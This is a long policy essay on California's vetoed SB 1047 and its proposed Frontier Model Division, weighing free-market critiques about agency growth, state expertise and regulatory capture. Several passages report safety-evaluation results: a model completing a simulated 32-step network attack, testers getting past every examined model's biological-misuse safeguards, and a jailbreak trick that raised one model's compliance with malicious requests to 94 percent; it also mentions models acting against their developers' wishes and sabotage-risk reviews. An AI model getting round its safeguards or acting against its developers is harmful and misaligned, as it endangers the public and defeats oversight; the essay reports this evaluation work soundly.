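*Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), by the economist William Niskanen, later chairman of the Cato Institute, sets out the classic theory of why officials want their offices to grow. Niskanen observed that an official's salary, reputation and power tend to rise with the office's budget. He also assumed that a legislature buys a service from a single bureau, that only the bureau knows what the service costs, and that the bureau can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

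In the model, the legislature will pay up to B = aQ − bQ² for an output Q, and producing it costs C = cQ + dQ². The best output is the one at which another unit is worth exactly what it costs, which is (a − c) / 2(b + d). A bureau that wants the largest possible budget keeps going until the total value only just covers the total cost, at (a − c) / (b + d), or twice as much. (This holds as long as the legislature still values extra output at that point.)

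If a = 10, b = 1, c = 2 and d = 1, in millions of dollars, the best output is two units, which are worth $16 million and cost $8 million. The bureau instead offers four units for $24 million. They are worth $24 million to the legislature and cost $24 million to produce, so the public gains nothing.

Niskanen's critics objected mainly to his assumption that the legislature is passive. Real legislators can hold hearings, compare costs, cut budgets and rewrite statutes. In a well-known 1983 study, Barry Weingast and Mark Moran examined the Federal Trade Commission, which many people thought had run out of control in the 1970s. They found that its activism, and its retreat at the end of the decade, followed changes in the views of the congressional committees that supervised it. Other economists doubted that officials care about the total budget, since a bigger budget mostly brings more work.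 Niskanen later accepted that officials are more likely to want spare money they can use as they please.

Officials also turn down work. The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed out that J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of narcotics enforcement for decades because he thought it would corrupt his agents and damage the bureau's reputation. Specialists who joined the division to study cyberattacks might likewise have resisted checking reading lists.

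This criticism weakens Ball's argument less than it weakens Niskanen's theory. In Niskanen's model the bureau pushes for growth and the legislature gives way, but in the school example legislators and unions do much of the pushing. If Weingast and Moran were right that agencies do what the politicians overseeing them want, the division would have grown or stayed small as the Legislature preferred, so Ball also needed a claim about which lobbies would win.

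### What the law would have allowed

Even if the division's staff had wanted to investigate AI tutors, they could only have advised the Attorney General, and any violation had to concern critical harm, such as mass casualties. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) contrasted this with other state measures, which address problems such as misinformation, abuse or discrimination. A biased history lesson would not count as critical harm. The child's question about bombs comes closer, but the definition of critical harm excluded information that was already public.

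The definition's catch-all for comparable harms was looser, but courts usually read such a phrase in light of the examples before it, which here were mass deaths and half a billion dollars of damage. Ball made a better point in The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a debate recorded before the June amendments. "Critical infrastructure" included hospitals, banks and telecommunications, and he thought a few days' outage at a wastewater plant might cost $500 million. The bill did not index its $500 million threshold to inflation. At 3 percent a year, that sum would be worth about $277 million in 2024 money after twenty years, so the bill would slowly have come to cover less exceptional cyberattacks. Its scope would have grown, but not towards the schools, and Ball accepted that the division probably couldn't lower the threshold itself.

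Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, replied to Ball in the same debate that the division only received certifications, had no rulemaking power and issued no licences, and that the Attorney General handled enforcement. He also said that the bill took no position on whether AI should replace human workers. Calvin did not mention the duty to implement the division's guidance, which stayed in the bill until 20 June. That duty gave the division its best opportunity to widen its work, because it could have added new topics to its testing guidance a few at a time.

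Even a weak suit could be useful, however. A company that had spent $1 billion on training computation could have faced a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation, and might have settled by promising to change its education product. Regulators do sometimes use a narrow power for unrelated ends. In May 2025 the Federal Communications Commission approved Verizon's purchase of another telecommunications company after Verizon agreed to end its diversity programmes. But Verizon needed the commission's approval, and the division would have had no similar power over companies. The Attorney General could have threatened to sue over a safety certificate, but can already sue businesses for unlawful or unfair practices. A union with friends in that office would mainly have gained a source of expert evidence from the division.

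Ball also argued that the division's fees would shield it from the ordinary budget process, so legislators could not easily shrink it if fears about AI faded. He overstated this, because the bill put the fees into a fund from which the division could spend only what the Legislature appropriated. But his worry had some basis, since legislators have less reason to cut an office funded by AI companies than one funded by taxpayers.

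A reader of Ball's essay pointed out that the technology industry also has money and influence, and could have lobbied the division to do nothing. Ball replied that this was regulatory capture, a different but equally serious danger. But the industry's influence also counts against his prediction. In the school story, the unions and their allies faced no opponent of comparable strength, whereas the companies that opposed SB 1047 in 2024 were strong enough to help get the division removed and then the bill vetoed.

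### The misinformation bet

Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote in his guide to the August text that regulators have certainly been known to go looking for things to regulate. He considered the objection moot, however, once the division was removed from the bill. The remaining Board of Frontier Models would issue regulations on audits and could adjust the compute thresholds, but nobody had to follow its guidance on preventing risks, and he trusted the courts to hold the state to the bill's list of harms. Ball was less impressed by the change. After the veto, Ball's *What Comes After SB 1047?* (2024) still listed a new regulator to oversee AI safety auditors among the bill's provisions.

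One critic challenged Mowshowitz's confidence with a hypothetical in which Governor Newsom sees a fake image on X, calls it a threat to democracy, and orders the Attorney General to shut down xAI's model, Grok. The Attorney General objects that SB 1047 covers only catastrophes, and Newsom asks what could be more catastrophic. The critic thought California's courts might accept this argument under the bill's catch-all for other grave harms.

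Defenders of the bill replied that the Attorney General would lose, and one was willing to bet on it. The critic then offered to bet that, if the bill became law and survived in the courts, the board would issue guidance on best practices covering misinformation, deceptive imagery or other topics with no clear connection to weapons or hacking. He set the deadline at the arrival of human-level AI, provided that was more than three years away. A defender objected that this was a much weaker claim, since optional guidance is not a judgment against a company. The critic noted that nobody had taken the bet.

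Because the bill was vetoed, nobody can know whether the division would have grown beyond catastrophic risk. Growth through recommendations was more plausible than growth through penalties, because a court must approve a penalty but may never see a recommendation. Guidance on misinformation would have fallen outside the board's purpose of preventing critical harm, but a company that could ignore it would have had little reason to challenge it. The company might also have found the guidance hard to ignore if customers or insurers started asking about it. Nathan Labenz, who supported the bill and hosted the debate between Ball and Calvin, shared some of the unease about the board. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, he recalled nearly withdrawing his support when revisions seemed to give the board too much power.

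Something close to the critic's story had already happened. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a video on X that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, and Governor Newsom declared that such manipulation should be illegal. He had a more direct way to act on this than through a frontier AI office. In September he signed bills against deceptive election content, and in October a federal judge blocked one of them on free speech grounds.

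### Whether a small agency prevents a larger one

Another reader of Ball's essay fully accepted his account of the incentives but still wanted the agency. This reader argued that an AI scandal will happen sooner or later, and that an existing agency will stretch its powers a little to be seen responding, whereas without one, politicians will write a new law in a panic that is broader and just as exposed to interest groups. Ball replied that industry and policy analysts should prepare for such a moment, which they could do at much lower cost than setting up a permanent agency.

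Some people in the technology industry found the reader's argument persuasive. According to Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* (2024), Mike Knoop dropped his earlier opposition because he had come to think the final bill did almost nothing and might prevent worse measures. But California's legislators did not treat one AI bill as a substitute for another. They had introduced more than 50 that session. One of them, AB 3211, would at first have required watermarks on all AI-generated content, though its author later limited it to images, video and audio. In 2025 the Legislature passed a narrow law on frontier models, SB 53, and in the same session passed a separate one on companion chatbots after reports of harm to teenagers. Passing both laws in one session suggests that a narrow safety law doesn't satisfy the demand for regulation, although it cannot show what would happen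 after a major disaster.

Supporters also disagreed with Ball about whether growth would be bad. Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, thought such a law would matter most if the dangers of AI emerged slowly enough for governments to respond step by step. An office that took on more work as it learned more about bioweapons would be doing what he hoped for. Ball's complaint applies instead to an office that extends its authority to matters unrelated to catastrophe.

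The size of the catastrophic risk affects the whole argument. One supporter of the bill told Ball that he had expected this sort of political distortion and thought it a reasonable tradeoff for protection against disaster. Ball answered that many people, probably including Wiener, believed the bill would have little or no downside. In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* (2024), written earlier in the dispute, Ball had acknowledged that their differences over the bill stemmed from a profound disagreement about existential risk. Someone who expects catastrophes will think the division would have been busy with them and will tolerate some expansion into other matters, while someone who doesn't expect them will see only the expansion.

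### The privacy agency's rules on automated decisions

California already had a specialised regulator whose rules came to affect AI. In November 2020, voters approved Proposition 24, which created the California Privacy Protection Agency to enforce the state's privacy law and write regulations under it. The proposition required rules on people's rights to learn about, and opt out of, businesses' use of "automated decisionmaking technology", a term it did not define. It also guaranteed the agency $10 million a year, adjusted for the cost of living, which is closer to the protected budget Ball feared than anything in SB 1047.

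The agency published its first draft of these rules in November 2023 and opened the formal rulemaking a year later. The draft covered technology that made a decision, replaced human judgment or substantially facilitated it, so a score could count even if a manager made the final decision. Businesses would have had to offer notices and opt-outs for important decisions, such as those about credit, housing, jobs and health care. The same requirements would have applied to some profiling of workers and students and to behavioural advertising. Companies would also have had to write risk assessments before using personal information to train certain AI systems, and the draft mentioned large language models by name.

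Business groups objected, and so did Alastair Mactaggart, a member of the agency's board who had sponsored Proposition 24. He voted against opening the rulemaking because he thought the draft went too far. In February 2025 a group of state legislators told the agency that it had no authority to regulate AI, and in April Newsom warned it about unintended consequences and costs. The agency's economists had estimated that the whole package, which included cybersecurity audits, would cost about $3.5 billion in the first year.

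The board then narrowed the draft by removing the references to artificial intelligence, dropping behavioural advertising from the rules on automated decisions, and limiting those rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The board adopted this version unanimously in July 2025, and the Office of Administrative Law approved it in September. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions, which cover finance, housing, education, employment and health care.

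Ball could fairly cite the draft, in which a specialised agency read an undefined phrase broadly enough to include the training of language models. The man who had sponsored the agency's founding law thought it had gone too far. The agency did this without a scandal or a campaign by the teachers' unions. But it had an explicit instruction to regulate automated decisions about ordinary people, so it was widening a task it already had. Without such an instruction, the division would have had to move from weapons and cyberattacks to schools. The privacy agency could also bind companies by regulation, while after 20 June the division could mostly just make recommendations.

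The politics were also the opposite of what Ball described. The governor and the legislators who intervened wanted a narrower rule and got one, even though the agency's basic funding did not depend on them. But this is only one agency, in a state whose largest companies had a lot to lose, and a fight with a powerful profession might have gone differently.

An earlier episode fits the last step of Ball's argument better. The Legislature passed the Delete Act in 2023, before the agency had finished its rules on automated decisions. The act transferred the state's register of data brokers from the Attorney General to the agency, and told the agency to build a system that would let people ask every registered broker to delete their data. Within three years of its creation, the agency had a larger job and new powers. But the new work was still about privacy, and elected legislators had voted for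 it.

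## Whether the state knew enough to set safety standards

Even if the division had dealt only with catastrophic risks, it would still have had to tell developers how to prevent them. Critics doubted that it could, for two reasons they often conflated. They thought that a state office could not hire people who understood frontier models, and that nobody in government or industry yet knew which safety practices worked. Money and good recruiting could have solved the first problem, but even a division staffed by the best researchers in the field would have opened without knowing which practices worked.

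### Could California have hired the staff?

The argument that the state couldn't hire people able to do the work appears less often in the written opposition to SB 1047 than one might expect. In May 2024, the Software and Information Industry Association and nine other business groups sent a letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee (SIIA 2024). The letter said the division and a planned public computing cluster would together cost the state "tens of millions of dollars" in a difficult budget year. It also objected to the division's "ambiguous and ambitious purview", which included inventing new safety tests, but it didn't raise the hiring argument. ITIF's *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*, written in the month Wiener introduced the bill, didn't raise it either. Anthropic came closest in July, when it wrote that the state agencies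 "lack firsthand experience developing frontier models".

The argument is still reasonable, because the state paid much less than frontier AI developers did. An economic analysis published by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) put the average wage in one AI-related research industry in California at $215,968 in 2023. That industry includes much ordinary engineering and scientific research, so the average understates what frontier developers paid. In 2024 they advertised salaries of $300,000 or more for research engineers, plus shares. The state paid its senior technical grades roughly $100,000 to $150,000 and its governor about $234,000.

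The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not estimate the division's cost in its June analysis, but later bills give some idea of the scale. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53, the narrower 2025 law, reported that the state Department of Justice expected to spend $2 million a year on eight positions and outside consultants. The Legislature's analysis of SB 69, a bill from the same session that proposed an AI expertise programme in the same department, put the cost at $7 million a year for 28 positions and consultants. Both work out at $250,000 a position. Since that has to cover pensions, health insurance and the consultants as well as salaries, neither budget is large enough to pay what a frontier developer offers.

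In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislators on the budget, estimated that a proposed commission to oversee frontier AI companies would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The division would have had narrower duties, mostly reading documents and writing guidance, so between $7 million and the low tens of millions seems a fair guess for its cost.

Developers could have afforded to fund the division through its fees. If five of them had shared a $7 million budget, each would have paid $1.4 million, or 1.4 percent of the computing cost of a model at the bill's $100 million floor. Funding would have been harder at the start, because no model on the market in mid-2024 met the bill's definition and the division would have needed to recruit its specialists before it had anyone to charge.

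### Anthropic's case that the answers did not exist yet

Anthropic (2024) set out the second doubt most fully, in a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic wrote that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk and that the law should supply some, but it objected to the state judging safety plans before anything had gone wrong.

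The letter conceded that penalizing poor safety protocols before anyone was hurt might suit an industry whose engineers already agreed on good practice. But it argued that best practices in AI safety were still "the subject of original scientific research", so the bill and the agencies might "simply be wrong" about what prevents a catastrophe. Developers would then spend effort and money on measures that protected nobody. Anthropic also called safety protocols "wet clay" and worried that premature standards could lock the industry into poor methods.

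Anthropic's best evidence was its own experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy commits the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to strengthen its safeguards as those capabilities appear. Anthropic's leaders, including the chief executive, had worked on the text for months, but staff found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

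The policy revision that Anthropic published in October 2024 illustrates this ambiguity. The old policy had named some placeholder tests, and it was unclear whether the company could replace them with better ones without formally amending the policy. Staff had also finished one set of tests three days late. These are small matters inside a company, but under SB 1047 a senior executive would have had to swear under penalty of perjury that the company had complied with similarly worded duties.

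Anthropic also raised a practical problem with the bill's testing rules, which required developers to write test procedures before training began, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. A large training run can last several months, and better tests may appear in that time, so a developer cannot fully specify at the start which tests it will run at the end.

Anthropic wrote in the letter that it had applied its policy to two major launches and found it "an effective means of managing the risks", but also that current models were, in most cases, not yet capable of catastrophic harm. If so, the policy had never been tested on a model dangerous enough to show whether it worked, and "effective" could only mean that staff had managed to carry it out. This inconsistency supports Anthropic's larger argument, because it suggests that even the company with the oldest such policy had no direct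 evidence of its value.

But there was wide agreement on the outline of a safety protocol. According to the letter, sixteen companies had promised in May 2024 to publish frameworks of this kind, and Anthropic wanted the law to require one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement". However, nobody could specify which tests are sufficient, how hard testers must try to bring out a hidden ability, or how large a margin of safety to leave.

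How much was known also varied from one duty to the next. Protecting a model's weights from theft is largely a matter of computer security, in which banks and armed forces have decades of practice. Testers can check whether a model helps with a known kind of cyberattack by having it attempt one. Very little was known in 2024 about models that act on their own against their developers' wishes. A careful office could have written firm advice on protecting weights, provisional advice on testing for cyberattacks and almost none on models acting on their own. The objection that the state knew too little is strong against an office that wrote all three with equal confidence, which the bill did nothing to prevent.

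Anthropic wanted the state to leave the content of protocols alone, and to hold a company liable after a catastrophe if its protocol fell short of "best practices or relevant standards" in a way that contributed to the catastrophe. A court would then decide what counted as good practice. Waiting until then has a real advantage, because more evidence would exist. But jurors who know that a disaster happened tend to think it was foreseeable.

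Some business critics concluded instead that Washington should write the standards first. SIIA and its partners thought it would "make far more sense" to let NIST finish its work. ITIF praised the same work but also quoted an admission, in an academic paper on regulating frontier models, that "we even lack certainty about the capabilities of existing systems". If that is true, NIST was in the same position as California. These critics had a fair point about duplication, since a developer gains nothing from two sets of tests, but wanting NIST to set the standards is hard to reconcile with believing that nobody could.

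### Hayek's argument and where it stops fitting

The economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" gave free-market writers the classic form of the knowledge argument. He argued that a planning board, however clever, could not run an economy as well as a market because it would need facts that no one person holds, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. The people on the spot know these things and act on them, and prices let them adjust to one another without anyone collecting the facts. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

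Anthropic made a similar point when it wrote of developers' "specialized knowledge and empirical insights". Much of what a laboratory knows about testing is local and short-lived. An engineer may know that a model did badly on a test only because the instructions confused it, or that a software tool released last month has made an old test too easy. A state office would learn this late, if at all, and a rule based on it might be out of date by the time it was published.

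Hayek's argument applies less well to frontier AI because far fewer people hold the relevant knowledge. He was writing about facts scattered among millions of people, which no survey could collect. In 2024, perhaps half a dozen American companies could train a model near the bill's threshold, so an official could have consulted all of them directly. Hayek also made an exception for scientific knowledge, where he accepted that "a body of suitably chosen experts may be in the best position", though he warned that someone would still have to choose the experts. How to test whether a model could help build a weapon seems closer to a scientific question than to the local, changing facts Hayek had in mind, such as which ships have room for more cargo.

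Prices also convey the scarcity of a good such as tin much better than they convey catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer has assets of $20 billion, its model could do $100 billion of damage, and a $50 million safeguard would reduce the chance of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard would save the public $100 million on average. It would save the company at most $20 million, because the company can't lose more than it owns. Prices would therefore give a company that considered only its own finances no reason to add the safeguard.

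In a later lecture Hayek described competition as a way of discovering things that nobody could know beforehand. That is closer to Anthropic's case for letting companies experiment. If five developers each used a different test with an independent 60 percent chance of revealing a certain danger, the probability that at least one test would reveal it would be 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 percent. If the state made all five use the same test, the probability would be 60 percent. This is a strong argument against a single compulsory test, but it assumes that whoever finds the danger tells the others. If each company keeps its results to itself, each model still has only a 60 percent chance of protection, the same as under a single compulsory test.

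Companies have several reasons not to share what they learn from safety testing. A good testing method may be worth money to a rival, a detailed account of how a model failed a weapons test could help somebody who wants the weapon, and a written record of known dangers could help a plaintiff in a lawsuit. The division's more modest tasks, collecting protocols and publishing anonymous incident reports, would have helped with this problem, because it could pass on what developers had seen without knowing which practices worked. SIIA and its partners also worried that the state would not keep the documents secure, and preferred that developers hold the files themselves. That would have protected secrets but left each company to learn from its own mistakes.

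### What the bill did about the division's ignorance

Supporters of SB 1047 had a good answer to part of the objection after 20 June, when developers only had to consider the division's guidance rather than follow it. A developer given a mistaken recommendation would then have had to spend some hours reading and write an explanation. Anthropic acknowledged the change in its letter a month later, putting the word "consider" in quotation marks, but it still feared a lawsuit. A developer that ignored bad advice might have had to persuade a judge that the advice was bad, while the office that wrote it advised the other side.

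According to SIIA, the 30 April version of the bill also required the division to publish guidance on technical thresholds and benchmarks by July 2026 and to update it at least every 24 months. The guidance was narrower than general safety advice, since it was to cover which models fell under the bill and which qualified for the exemption. This schedule was better than none, but it would have been slow, given that Anthropic rewrote its own policy after thirteen months and that agencies often update rules no more frequently than they have to.

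Outside experts could have made up for some gaps in the staff. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reserved one seat each on the supervising board for the AI industry, academia and the open-source community, and the division would have consulted an advisory committee on open-source models. Some of these advisers would have built frontier models, which answers the complaint that officials never had. Their advice would have helped less where experts disagree about the science. An office under pressure to publish might have turned that disagreement into a compromise that none of the experts would defend individually.

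NIST's experience suggests that an agency could nevertheless have written something useful. In July 2024, the month of Anthropic's letter, NIST published draft guidelines on managing the risk that people will misuse powerful models. It took comments and issued a second draft the following January. Because the guidelines were voluntary, it was easier to admit mistakes. An agency that has fined people under its first draft has more reason to defend it. As proposed after 20 June, the division fell between a voluntary adviser and an enforcer, because its recommendations were optional but could come up in court.

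### The British and American evaluators

Britain has tested the hiring claim directly. It set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 with £100 million, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has advertised research posts at up to £145,000, which is high for the civil service but low for an AI company.

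The budget of Britain's AI Safety Institute was enough to attract people with the experience the critics thought governments would lack. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. In the United States, Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, joined the federal AI Safety Institute in 2024. Some researchers will evidently accept a pay cut for public work that interests them. But money mattered too, and the British budget is roughly twelve times what California's Department of Justice wanted for the 28 positions under SB 69.

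The institute's work in 2026 is technically serious. In March its researchers published tests of seven models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Each model could use 10 million tokens. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. In April the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could use more tokens, had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-guarded company. Still, an official would need this kind of measurement to identify which models deserve attention.

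The critics' second doubt was about precautions, and judging which ones are enough is harder than measuring a danger. The institute has made some progress on this. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared the safeguards that stop models from helping with biological misuse. Its testers had found a way round the safeguards of every system they examined, but this took ten minutes of expert effort for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A public body can therefore measure how much stronger some safeguards are than others. Whether seven hours is enough depends on who is attacking and what they could do afterwards, and the institute has not used the figure to set a minimum standard.

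The two doubts overlap a little, because the researchers a government hires also produce research, which over several years reduces the general ignorance. The division could hardly have done this on the same scale. It was required to issue guidance but not to run experiments, and its listed powers did not include testing a developer's model.

The American counterpart, part of NIST, is much smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. That September it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. An office with a budget close to what California might have afforded can produce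 a useful finding, but this one belongs to an agency with a century of experience in measurement and can call on the rest of the federal government.

The British and American testing institutes are national bodies that depend largely on voluntary access, although the Americans could test DeepSeek's models without its help because the models were public. Neither institute can fine a developer, and the British one cannot order a company to hand over an unreleased model. Companies cooperate partly because skilled outsiders find faults for them, and partly because the testers are not the people who will sue. California's division would have advised the Attorney General on violations, so a company that had found something worrying in its own model would have been less open with the division than with the British institute.

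The evaluators' record therefore refutes the claim that governments cannot recruit capable people, at least for a national body with a generous budget. It is much weaker evidence that a regulator would have learned as much as the evaluators have, because developers had good reasons to be more guarded with a regulator.

### California's hiring in 2026

California has begun to hire AI specialists without a Frontier Model Division. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. In an early 2026 Reuters interview, carried by EIN Presswire as *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme.

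Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian account of the same interview, says the programme is meant to build expertise inside the office. In the interview, Bonta discussed cases in which xAI's chatbot made sexual images and chatbots discussed sex or suicide with minors. An investigator who is good at those cases may not know how to test whether a model would help with a biological weapon.

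The Department of Justice has asked for authority to spend money on its new duties under SB 53 and will begin hiring once it has the funding, according to Eyragon, an editor at the trade publication Industry Insider. About $250,000 a year would go to consultants. The eight positions in the earlier estimate were for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, which is a sensible team for the job. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained that SB 53 prescribes no particular safety standards and has large developers explain their own. The department's lawyers mainly have to find out whether a company did what it said it would, and they can often settle that from emails and test logs.

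Other parts of the state government have gained deeper technical knowledge. In June 2026 two AI science advisors started work at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and the Department of Technology, on placements run by the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST, 2026). Michael Chen, the advisor on emergencies, came from METR, a California nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, and had helped review a developer's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. He now works on safety incidents and the risks from models that companies use internally. CCST, which has an interest in promoting its scheme, spoke of "many outstanding candidates". Even so, the state found a specialist of the kind the critics thought it could not get. It has only two such advisors so far, and neither is responsible for writing safety standards for developers.

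## Whether the division would have been captured

Free-market critics also expected regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve a group that it regulates or answers to. Even a division that understood frontier models well could have written guidance that suited the companies it had learned from. But "capture" can mean that the division would go easy on the largest developers or that it would burden them on behalf of people who fear catastrophe, and a critic has to choose between those predictions.

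### Stigler's theory

The Chicago economist George Stigler gave the standard account of regulatory capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. In his account, politicians supply regulation in exchange for votes, campaign money and jobs from the industry.

Stigler thought an industry could want cash from the state, limits on new competitors, action against substitute products, or fixed prices. Most industries prefer limits on competitors to cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. He noted that the federal airline regulator had not allowed any new trunk carriers since 1938. In trucking, which also required a federal licence, the number of carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959, although freight grew enormously.

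Voters put up with this because each of them loses so little. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 39 million Californians to five companies. Each company gains $20 million and can afford lobbyists to defend the rule. Each resident loses about $2.56, too little to justify spending an afternoon reading about it. Sam Peltzman, a student and later a colleague of Stigler's, explained in ProMarket (2021) that Stigler took this point from the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that small, compact groups organise more easily.

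Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, gave several reasons for caution about Stigler's theory. They argued that he exaggerated the power of business, noting that Congress was deregulating airlines and trucking within a decade of his article, and that he barely distinguished legislators from the officials they supervise. His statistics could also be explained without industry influence. He found that states with longer rail hauls allowed heavier trucks, and inferred that railways fought trucks only where the two competed. But long hauls are common in thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people.

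In 1976 Peltzman put the theory into a model that predicts only partial capture. In the model, a regulator sets a price to win support from both the industry and its customers. The industry's profit peaks at the monopoly price, where a small price cut barely reduces profit but noticeably benefits customers. The regulator therefore sets the price below the monopoly price.

The division would have had few of the powers that Stigler said industries seek from regulators. It could not have licensed developers, set prices or paid subsidies. The bill required developers to publish uniform prices for access to covered models, but the Attorney General would have enforced that. The division could mainly have made compliance cheaper for some companies than for others. That would be worth lobbying for, but it is a much smaller benefit than the forty years of protection from new competitors that airlines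 got.

### Fees from the companies it oversaw

The Foundation for American Innovation called the fees that would fund the division a "terrible policy practice", arguing that agencies that depend on money from the industries they regulate are "less democratically accountable and more prone to regulatory capture".

The complaint about accountability does not fit the bill's text well. The bill required the division to charge enough to cover its reasonable costs and no more, so it could not have built up a surplus. The division would also have needed an appropriation from the Legislature to spend the fees. That rule was already in the April version, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), when the foundation wrote in late May.

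Neither rule resolves the complaint about capture, because the money would still have come from a handful of companies. That dependence matters more if a company can punish the regulator by taking its fees elsewhere. American banks could do this by switching to a different type of charter and paying a different agency. A Senate investigation reported in 2011 that Washington Mutual, a savings bank that failed in 2008, had provided 12 to 15 percent of the revenue of its main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision.

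If five developers had shared the division's costs equally, each would have paid 20 percent, a larger share than Washington Mutual paid of its regulator's budget. But the developers could not have switched to another agency. If one had stopped building covered models, the division could have made up the loss by charging the other four a quarter more. A developer's threat to leave would have worried the governor more than the division, because the state would have lost jobs and tax revenue.

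Research on banking comes closest to testing the effect of fees. State-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and for many of these banks the two alternate examinations on a schedule set by law. State supervisors depend largely on fees from the banks, while the federal agencies have generally not charged for these examinations. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that the two supervisors gave the same bank, so differences between banks could not explain the results. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly offset this by upgrading them more often. Banks reported more bad loans under federal supervision, and states with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures.

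The study did not isolate the effect of fees, because the supervisors also differ in their staff and their ties to the local economy. The working paper's abstract listed capture by industry among the explanations for some of the gap. The published article put more weight on state supervisors' concern for local economic conditions, and found no support for the idea that they were seeking jobs at banks. The concern for local conditions may be the more worrying result for California, because most of the companies the division would have overseen were among the state's large employers, and a different source of funding would not have changed that.

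Fees can also influence a regulator through the conditions attached to them, as drug regulation shows. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration, which agreed in return to deadlines for reviewing new drugs. The agency negotiates the terms with the industry every five years. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later, though agency staff disputed their data. If Carpenter was right, the harm came from the deadlines the agency had agreed to. SB 1047 attached no such commitment to its fees, and its fee clause had no expiry date that would have given developers a regular chance to bargain.

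### The seats on the board

The bill reserved one of the five seats on the division's supervising board for the AI industry and another for the open-source community. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted a range of perspectives to keep the division's work "fair and free of bias". A free-market critic could reasonably reply that the bill gave the regulated companies a vote on their own regulation.

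Two votes out of five are not a majority, and the two members might not have voted together. A company that sells access to a closed model could benefit from strict rules on publishing model weights, which the open-source member would presumably oppose. But the bill did not define either group, so a Meta employee or the founder of a ten-person startup could have qualified for either seat. California's conflict-of-interest law generally bars officials from decisions in which they have a financial stake, but it makes some allowance for members appointed under a statute to represent an industry.

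In a less familiar part of his theory, Stigler argued that politics gives small firms more influence than their market share would. When the federal government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8 percent. The open-source seat might likewise have produced exemptions for smaller companies, the opposite of the usual claim that large developers would capture the division.

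The governor's influence was a greater risk than the reserved seats. He would have chosen three of the board's five members, and he could have appointed an executive officer to run the board and dismissed that person at will. The 3 July text set no fixed terms for members. A developer that wanted a friendlier division would have done better to lobby the governor's office than to seek the industry seat. In August, legislators substituted a nine-member board, which changed the governor's share of appointments, but by then the board had no division to supervise.

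### The accreditation of auditors

In June 2024, the bill briefly required a release certificate that depended on auditors the division had accredited. Accreditation is close to occupational licensing. Stigler argued that members of an occupation seek licensing because it keeps competitors out, and that the public pays higher prices as a result.

Applied carefully, however, Stigler's theory predicts that AI auditors would have struggled to capture the division. Barbers and dentists serve the general public, and no single customer finds it worthwhile to fight their licensing rules. Stigler expected a small occupation that works for one industry with few employers to have trouble getting licensing, because those employers can organise against it. He noted that vets, whose main customers were livestock farmers, got licensing later in states with more livestock relative to the rural population.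 AI auditors would have had perhaps half a dozen customers, all rich and well represented in Sacramento.

Developers might still have tolerated a shortage of auditors if it hurt their rivals more. Suppose four accredited firms could each complete three audits a year, and developers wanted fifteen. A large developer with a long-term contract would get its certificate on time, while some newer companies would wait until the following year. Such a shortage would have been the bill's closest equivalent to Stigler's control of entry.

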